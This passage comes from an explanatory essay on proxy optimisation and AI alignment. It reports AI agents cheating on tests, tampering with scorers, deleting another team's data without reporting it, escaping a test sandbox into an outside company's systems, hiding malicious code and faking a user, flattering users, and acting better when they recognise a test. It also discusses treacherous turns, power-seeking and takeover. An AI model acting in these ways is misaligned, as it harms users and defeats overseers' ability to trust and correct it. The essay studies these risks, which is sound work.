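Variance is easier to reduce than bias. Averaging several answers from o4-mini cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. But long tasks are clearly possible when the agent can check its work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer checks every step of a formal proof, so mistakes don't accumulate unnoticed.

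### How often do the newest models cheat?

The most direct current comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, an AI security firm. One of its tests measures how often agents running on 20 different models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

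The table gives selected rates, including some from Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
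| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and some of the most capable models are among those that cheat least. Greater capability therefore doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' results, because they kept the flawed reward the same for every agent. Developers change their rewards, data and training methods from one model to the next, and these changes may explain the low rates.

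The improvement has also been quick. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5 percent of coding problems that had no honest solution, compared with 45.0 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20.0 percent and Opus 4.6 on 37.5 percent.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Honest behaviour in them is therefore evidence that a model's good behaviour generalises to cases it has not seen. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, including when it works as an agent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI built some of the alignment tests only after training had finished. It also warns that the absence of observed failures does not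 establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Other tests support that warning. A company called Goodhart Labs ran its own unfinished benchmark on two of the models in the table. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, although both score 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's test. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. But Opus 5.5's rate was about seven times higher on one test than on the other, which suggests that no single number can serve as a model's rate of cheating.

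Computer security tasks produce especially high rates of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 such tasks and had every attempt audited. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Without those passes, the average fell to 26.1 percent. Strict instructions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure, and four models cheated more when told not to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on security tasks, and that most of them would not admit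 it when asked.

Developers also cannot count on a model's reasoning to reveal its cheating. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising what a model wrote in its reasoning made it mention its cheating less but did not make it cheat less, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

### Honest, or aware of the test?

A low rate of cheating is less reassuring if the model can tell that somebody is measuring it. In an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent.

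Even without the added line, the newer model cheated much less than the older one, so training had improved something. But part of its good behaviour depended on what it believed about the situation. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 still made false claims about its solutions and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The large improvement was in avoiding obvious traps, and falling for those is the easiest kind of cheating for a developer to test for.

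Anthropic's investigation found more signs of evaluation awareness in newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's figures from automated audits that used tools for reading a model's internal activity. The model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent of those for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the company says little about how the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or by how much.

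*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises a similar objection to OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI took some of its hardest security problems and hid a second answer in the surrounding test software, where the model could find it by cheating. The critic argues that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass this test. The same is true of almost any test of behaviour, so the objection alone is weak evidence against Astra. The objection is stronger now that a single sentence about testing has changed another leading model's behaviour by a factor of five.

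The rate of cheating also does not measure how serious each case is. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. A weaker agent with the same wrong aim would have failed to get out of the test environment.

Developers monitoring real use have so far found milder misbehaviour. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes one kind that appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. The model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, although the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A rate just below 0.01 percent would still mean almost 100,000 cases per billion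 outputs.

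## What happens when one proxy is pursued across a whole society?

Small errors across a billion outputs may largely cancel out or may add up, depending on whether they tend in the same direction. If a hundred banks each rely on their own loan officers, an applicant whom one bank turns down for an odd reason can try another. If all hundred banks use the same scoring system, they will all turn the applicant down for that reason, even if the system is no more capable than the loan officers it replaced.

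### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a system makes N decisions, and the error in each has two parts. One is a bias b, which is the same every time. The other is random noise with standard deviation σ, independent from one decision to the next. The total bias is Nb. The variances of independent noise add up to Nσ², so the typical size of the total noise is σ√N. Bias therefore grows relative to noise as

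Nb / (σ√N) = (b/σ)√N.

If the bias in each decision is a hundredth of the noise, b = 0.01σ, then after 100 decisions the total bias is a tenth of the typical total noise. After 10,000 decisions the two are equal, and after 100 million the total bias is a hundred times larger.

The average error per decision is still only b, so scale doesn't make each decision worse. Whether the total matters depends on what the decisions are about. Overcharging every borrower by a penny ruins nobody, but a slight slant in the news that 100 million voters read could decide a close election. A bias this small is also hard to find. A tester would need about 40,000 decisions with known right answers to detect it at two standard errors. Once someone has found it, though, a single change to the system can remove it everywhere, which isn't possible with the habits of ten thousand loan officers.

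Using several AI systems helps less than it might seem, because their errors are correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research typically found among human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts removes only 15 percent of the error variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, but 53 percent if the correlation is 0.2. The comparison with humans probably exaggerates the difference, because all forecasters miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens, even if they think independently.

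*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when different companies had built them.

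Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job, each using a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if every firm had chosen at random. These rejections weren't necessarily mistakes, because 20 firms with perfect judgement would all interview the same quarter of applicants and reject everyone else.

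Competition may not restore variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm even when society would be better off with noisier, independent judgements. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), three companies accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that coding assistants appear to standardise the style of people's programs while their approaches to the problem stay diverse.

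### A forecast that changes what it predicts

A widely used system also changes the behaviour it measures. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues' simplest model involves a biased coin, which can stand for a group of borrowers. Suppose 60 percent would default if the bank's forecast had no effect, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent adds 0.3 points to the default rate. A forecast of 60 percent then produces a default rate of 63 percent. The bank retrains on the new data and forecasts 63 percent, which produces a rate of 63.9 percent. The forecast and the default rate eventually meet at 64.3 percent, a point they call performatively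 stable. The bank can then see from its records that the model is perfectly calibrated, but not that the forecasts caused 4.3 points of the default rate.

If the bank chose its forecast to minimise average squared error, taking its own influence into account, it would forecast 75 percent instead of the stable value, and the default rate would be 67.5 percent. The forecast would be 7.5 points too high, but its average squared error would still be lower than the stable forecast's, because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50 percent. A system capable enough to find this solution would be rewarded for making people more predictable at their expense, which is a form of causal Goodhart.

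Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Otherwise it can swing back and forth forever. A traffic app might forecast a jam and send drivers elsewhere, leaving the road empty. It would then detect the empty road, forecast clear traffic and cause a jam by sending drivers back.

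Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also settle when the influence is strong. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the videos with high predictions more prominence, so people watch them for longer. If fₜ is the current prediction, the next one is

fₜ₊₁ = (s + βfₜ) / (1 + δ).

Here s is the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the prediction, β is the strength of the feedback, and δ is a penalty that shrinks predictions. When β is positive and less than 1 + δ, the predictions converge on s / (1 + δ − β). The platform can always choose a δ large enough to keep β below 1 + δ. If β is the same for every video, the videos end up ranked by s, whatever the model predicted at the start.

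This is a good answer to the fear that every feedback loop runs out of control, but it doesn't solve the proxy problem. The strength of the feedback, β, can differ between videos. With no penalty, a video with s = 10 minutes and β = 0.5 ends at 20 minutes, while one with s = 8 minutes and β = 0.7 ends at nearly 27, so the video with the weaker signal ends with more watch time. Also, s is only the stable part of *watch time*. Hardt suggests that it might represent a video's quality, but it might also represent how hard the video is to stop watching, and retraining would recover that just as accurately.

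### The flattering update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several signals already used in training. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report testing each change separately, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause of the flattery.

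Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version while others keep the old one. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial liked it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because a second measurement gives little protection against errors it shares with the first. The test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which overlap heavily with what the new reward signal had trained the model to improve.

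The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Global reach spread the error widely within a day, but it also brought complaints quickly, and one company could reverse the error for everyone.

The same problem is harder to notice when it is fainter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

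In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of such conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who submitted ratings could explain this. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. But the higher ratings are a reason to expect that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would make distortion more likely in these conversations.

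### What Twitter's ranking selected

Recommendation systems optimised for engagement across whole societies before chatbots came into mass use. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how this affected the Twitter feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or engage in other ways.

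A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered a chronological feed of the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets in random order. Comparing the two feeds separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people choose to follow. The table gives the differences between the feeds in units of standard deviation, which measures how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

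| What participants rated | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

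Engagement had some value as a proxy. Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets selected for engagement to those in a chronological feed, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent longer on the platform with the engagement feed, so a manager watching usage would have seen only success.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so collected. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might get a different result. What people say they want may serve them better than what they click on, but it is still a proxy for what is good for a society.

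The audit doesn't show that the ranking polarised the country. It captured one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users overall. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on polarisation over periods of up to three months. Neither study could measure how ranking changes what people write. If users learn that anger spreads, they may write angrier tweets, which would also appear in the chronological feed, so the audit would understate the ranking's full effect.

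### Steering by what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano extends the problem from feeds to institutions in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task. It can search huge numbers of strategies for any goal with a score, so it helps more with reducing *reported* crime than with preventing crime, and more with raising *reported* life satisfaction than with helping people live well.

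In his scenario, each institution keeps improving its own metric. Companies make more profit, at first by serving customers and eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. The police reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Legislation looks more and more effective because people lose the ability to see the problems it was meant to solve.

For a while, people fix these faults with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. Later the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about unaided, so they use trial and error to improve the oversight too, which requires another easily measured target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really are getting richer for a time. A country that slows down also falls behind its rivals. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano added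 that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes, partly because the collective system they had built could stop them.

Much of the scenario's early part resembles ordinary lobbying and bureaucracy. This makes it believable but weakens it as a forecast, since societies have long lived with those problems. The forecast depends on AI improving the pursuit of easily measured goals faster than it improves human judgement. Christiano gives a good reason to expect this, which is that trial and error requires a score. But the same systems could help Bob check Alice's claims or help a regulator find fraud, and he doesn't estimate which effect will be larger.

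### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them through votes, strikes and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions have always depended on human work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers to spread it.

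This explains why profit, growth and tax revenue have been tolerable proxies for human welfare. It was hard to raise them for long without paying, feeding and educating large numbers of people. If AI systems do the work, companies and governments can raise the same figures without most of the population. The target can stay the same while the condition that tied it to people's interests stops holding, as in extremal Goodhart.

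Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. They also argue that one institution can't easily make up for the failure of another. If wages collapse and the state taxes AI companies to give everyone an income, citizens will depend on the state for money while the state no longer relies on their taxes. The economic remedy therefore makes the political problem worse. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing profits on shaping policy and public opinion.

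In this account, every AI system can follow its local instructions without seeking power, while competition still pushes firms and states to hand more decisions to AI because those that keep people in charge fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly to human extinction. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

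The argument makes a strong case that institutions would come to need people less, but a weaker case that they would then stop serving people. Pensioners no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These examples show that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But both come from countries where most work, including government and defence, still requires people, so they are limited evidence about a country where it doesn't.

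### When do markets, laws and users correct a bad proxy?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would check it, such as people noticing what is happening to them, organising and resisting. This criticism applies less well to Christiano's scenario, because he expects popular pressure for reform. He thinks that pressure will be badly aimed, so he disagrees with Jedlička about whether resistance would work. Jedlička also expects fear of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict of its own.

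*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) gives three useful conditions for correction, although it proposes them for the design of AI systems. Observers must be able to see the system's state, drift must produce signals they can detect, and the system must respond when they adjust it. The GPT-4o update met all three. Users recognised the flattery and complained within days, and OpenAI had the old version ready.

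The people who can correct a proxy must also want to. OpenAI did, because its product was embarrassing the company. Twitter's users could switch to a chronological feed, but the company had little commercial reason to give up a ranking that kept people on the platform longer. Where every firm gains from the same harmful proxy, a firm that drops it alone may lose business, so the correction has to come from law or collective action.

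A faulty system also has to be corrected before people adapt to it. Restoring an old model takes a day, but it doesn't bring back a skill that workers have stopped learning or a friendship that someone has let lapse. And the evidence of harm has to come from a source other than the proxy. For example, crime surveys can reveal that the police are discouraging complaints, because the surveys include people who never complained.

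*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the objection that giving AI systems a legal identity would speed up disempowerment. It argues that the main protections are political, because people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that relying on law in this way is circular, since AI agents already write some of the law and some of the code it is supposed to control. This does little harm as long as legislators can still judge the quality of drafts they did not write.

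## What is different once the system is more capable than its overseers?

People who supervise a system more capable than themselves are like legislators who cannot judge a draft and have to trust whoever wrote it. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares these supervisors to a five-year-old in charge of a tough adult.

Four things change once the system is more capable than its overseers. It has options that nobody has tested, the concepts behind its goal may shift, it may recognise when it is being tested, and a single failure may be permanent.

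### Options beyond the tests

The help-desk system became harmful after its owners gave it access to a database. A more capable system can find or invent new options itself, and it can do harm with just one new plan that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true objective.

Developers can test a system only in the world as it is now. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), they cannot observe how it would behave if somebody had already cured cancer or invented nanotechnology. Fewer tests are also safe to run on a more capable system. A system that is very good at manipulating people may be dangerous to interview, and one very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on an ordinary network.

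New technology can also separate goals that used to go together. Before contraception, someone who wanted sex and someone who wanted many descendants would often have behaved alike, so an observer would have had trouble telling them apart.

### Concepts that no longer fit

A system may also change how it understands the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states an agent uses to model the world.

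One proposal is to translate the goal from the agent's old model of the world into its new one. Suppose the goal is a function U that gives a value to each state in the old model. The agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones, so that a new state s has the value U(φ(s)). If φ matches s to several old states with different probabilities, the agent averages their values, weighted by those probabilities.

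To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction, that lets each model imitate the other most closely. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same answer as if we had made the prediction in the original model. The two models should also predict the same observations. KL divergence measures how far the predictions differ.

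De Blanc tried this on an agent that modelled its world as a corridor with four positions and had the goal of standing at the right-hand end. The agent then learned that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. The agent's goal therefore assigned a value of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to every other position, which is what most people would expect.

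This case was easy because the agent could see the ends of the corridor. If its goal had been the second position from the left, the same map would have given a value of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle one, but nothing shows that the designers would have chosen those values. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation in large models. The method also requires a starting model that the programmers understand, which the developers of today's neural networks do not have.

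People have been through many such changes without much harm. Physicists, for example, kept using thermometers after they adopted quantum mechanics. Trouble is more likely when a concept covers several things that used to occur together but no longer always do. For most of history, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain activity stopped within minutes of one another. Ventilators could keep a patient's breathing and heartbeat going after brain activity had stopped, so doctors had to decide which of the three determined whether the patient was alive. A system told to keep people alive might face many choices like this, possibly before its overseers knew there was anything to decide.

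### A system that recognises a test

In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Claude Fable 5.2 did something like this when it cheated much less in a test that the prompt described as a benchmark.

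Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the extreme case. Like the smile-counting system that behaved reassuringly and waited, a system with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well only while its developers can still stop it. Once they can't, the same goal leads it to behave differently.

This requires a system to care about something beyond the test, understand that its developers could modify it, and keep up the pretence every time. A system that cares only about the task in front of it gains nothing by waiting. A sudden change for the worse doesn't prove there was any pretence, since the system may have behaved well sincerely until it found a better way to reach its goal.

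AI systems can already conceal what they have done. Christiano described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. Field reports that the agent then hid the evidence from the code's maintainer and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. Because the agent was working on its assigned challenge, the case is evidence of an ability to deceive but not of a hidden long-term goal.

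### No second attempt

In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith divides the worst case into two claims, that superintelligent systems might become able to take power from humanity permanently and that they might want to. He asks people who doubt the first claim to consider the second separately, because if the first were true, everyone's safety would depend on what the systems wanted.

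He calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives a system a real chance of successful rogue behaviour, such as escaping its developers' control, and a safe input if it does not. Developers can train and test on safe inputs repeatedly, but they can only find out how the system responds to dangerous ones by risking rogue behaviour. After a complete loss of control, they could not start again.

People sometimes get things right the first time. The Moon landing worked, and most people are sure, without having tested it, that their best friend wouldn't kill them given the chance. But with AI there would be many first times, because each new set of dangerous inputs is another one.

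Whether a failure is final also depends on how well people can respond. Gibbs reports Christiano's worry that an AI system resisting shutdown could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the trouble came from the AI, a company or a government abusing its powers. Christiano also fears that a country might not discover that its own AI development is unsafe until a rival has obtained the technology, and might then be unwilling to stop.

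### Do most goals favour gaining power?

A system could be capable of taking power without being motivated to do so. The usual reason for expecting it to seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that certain intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A system that closes help-desk tickets and one that designs bridges have different goals, but both must stay switched on to do their work, and both can do more of it with more computers.

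Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help an agent to achieve its goals, for many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first is easy to accept, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

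Several researchers have tried to prove versions of instrumental convergence mathematically. In a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise the sum of the values it assigns to each. The agent will strip resources from any region it doesn't care about, and from a region it does care about if those resources produce more value elsewhere. If humanity lives in a region that the agent strips, it will lose the resources it depends on.

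Thorstad makes five objections to theorems of this kind:

- They often prove something else, for instance that an agent will keep its options open or avoid being shut down.
- They treat the agent as clever enough to defeat humanity but model its mind with simple forms of reinforcement learning.
- They assume almost nothing about the designers. Turner and colleagues (2021) prove that any desirable reward function has many undesirable variants, which is a reason to choose rewards carefully but does not show that careful designers will fail.
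- Some of the threats they identify have simple technical fixes.
- They describe agents with little or no moral understanding or motivation.

The objection about simple models is the weakest of these. If a certain behaviour earns the most reward, that remains true however sophisticated the agent's thinking is. A stronger objection is that a trained system may not maximise reward at all. The point about morality needs care too, because a system can understand that something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Thorstad recognises this difference and reasonably asks for an argument that the motivation will be missing, which the theorems don't provide. He shows that these proofs give little reason to expect advanced systems to seek power, but not that such systems won't seek it.

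Whether a system tries to seize power depends on how the attraction of power compares with whatever counts against seizing it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith lists the factors: how much the system wants the power, how content it is without it, how averse it is to the means, and how much it fears failure. Suppose a system would gain 10 points from taking power, lose 100 if it tried and failed, and count 5 points against the attempt itself. It will try only if its chance of success is above about 95 percent. A system with these motives is safe while it is too weak to have that chance, but it can become unsafe as it grows more capable, without any change in what it wants. If it counted 12 points against the attempt, it would not try even if it were certain of success.

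An aversion to certain means of gaining power can also constrain a system less as it becomes more capable. A system that refuses to lie might find a way to gain power without lying, and the more routes it has, the more likely it is that one of them breaks none of its rules.

### Does good behaviour in a weak system count as evidence?

Danaher's objection offered thorough testing before release as the obvious safeguard, and the comparison with two barrels of balls showed why testing gives no guarantee. Yudkowsky has a stronger reply for systems that know what their testers hope to see. Suppose a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let him steal ten billion from you if he were a con man. On Tuesday you repeatedly ask him for a five-dollar bill, and he hands one over every time. This tells you almost nothing about whether he will pay on Wednesday,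 because a con man would also hand over the five dollars.

In general, a test changes the odds according to the likelihood ratio:

odds of safety after a pass = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe).

If a safe system and an unsafe one are equally likely to pass, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Suppose developers initially give a system a 70 percent chance of being safe, a 20 percent chance of being openly faulty and a 10 percent chance of being a perfect pretender. Safe systems and pretenders pass every test, while openly faulty ones pass half of them. After ten passes, the developers can practically rule out an open fault, but the probability that the system is a pretender has risen to 12.5 percent, and the probability that it is safe has risen to 87.5 percent. A thousand more passes would leave both figures practically unchanged.

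Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares Bostrom's treacherous turn argument with one from the philosophy of religion. Some suffering seems to serve no purpose, and many philosophers take this as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists answer that human minds are too limited to tell whether the suffering really has no purpose. Bostrom, on Danaher's reading, similarly argues that people can't infer that an AI is benevolent from how it seems. Critics of sceptical theism say that it undermines ordinary beliefs and practices, and Danaher argues that the treacherous turn could do the same. This might show that the argument is absurd, or it might be one more reason to fear such systems.

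An important difference between the two cases is that anyone can explain why a con man would be polite, but nobody can say what good a particular child's death was supposed to serve. Yudkowsky's reply is also narrower than Danaher's comparison suggests, because it applies only to evidence from the short-term behaviour of a system that can plan and deceive.

Behaviour still provides some evidence when a system may be pretending. The likelihood ratio is 1 only if the system pretends flawlessly, and a system that is still learning to deceive will make mistakes. Tests on systems too weak to pretend give accurate results, but those aren't the systems people are worried about. The most useful results may come from systems in between, which are capable enough to resemble their successors but not yet skilled enough to avoid being caught.

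Better evidence has to be hard for a pretender to fake. In the example, suppose a tool that reads the system's internal activity clears every safe system but only one pretender in five. The probability that a system is safe would then rise from 87.5 to about 97 percent if the tool cleared it. Yudkowsky suggests keeping a record of a system's thoughts that it cannot erase, to catch the first intention to hide them.

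Carlsmith also discusses deliberately training a system to scheme and checking whether researchers' tools detect it. Researchers can study the ingredients of scheming, such as long-term goals and awareness of the situation, in systems that have only one of them. They can also offer a system a fake opportunity to go rogue, although a sufficiently capable one may see through it. He warns against training on the results of a detection method, because this can teach a system to hide its scheming instead of stopping. It is safer to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking.

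### The sharp left turn

The discussion so far has assumed that the system has a fixed goal its overseers failed to see. Growth in capability could also undo alignment that was real. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) predicts that AI systems will at some point work very well far outside the settings they trained in, and will be able to reshape the world as humans can and chimpanzees cannot. Soares expects their alignment not to generalise along with their capability, and calls this the "sharp left turn".

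One reason to expect a difference is that experience corrects a system's mistaken beliefs but not its wrong goals. A system with a false idea about chemistry will find that its experiments fail, whereas a plan for the wrong goal can work perfectly. Supporters of this idea often draw an analogy with evolution, which gave people the ability to reach the Moon but not the goal of spreading their genes.

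*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the prediction into three claims. The first is that capabilities will generalise to many domains, perhaps all at once and perhaps suddenly. The second is that alignment techniques that worked before will stop working. The third is that people will fail to intervene. The danger does not depend on the turn being sharp. If capabilities grew gradually, people would have more warning but could still misread it or act too slowly.

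Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that evolution is no evidence for a sharp left turn. Natural selection changes genes, which shape how a brain learns but do not store what it has learned. For most of prehistory, nearly everything a person worked out was lost when they died. When culture began to preserve more of it, human abilities grew rapidly while human genes stayed almost the same. AI training directly adjusts the network that holds the knowledge, and developers already pass on much of what one model learned to the next, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

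This is a good objection to the analogy, but it deals mainly with how suddenly capability will grow. The difference between beliefs and goals remains, and how much it matters depends on where the feedback comes from. People who grade a system's work can correct its goals as well as its beliefs, at least where they can judge the work. An agent that spends months learning from its own experiments gets most of its corrections from the world, which puts it closer to the human case.

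*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalises farther than capability. One argument for it is that judging an action is often easier than carrying it out, so a language model can recognise that a fraud is wrong long before it could carry one out competently. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much supervision AI systems will have, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

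### Strange drives

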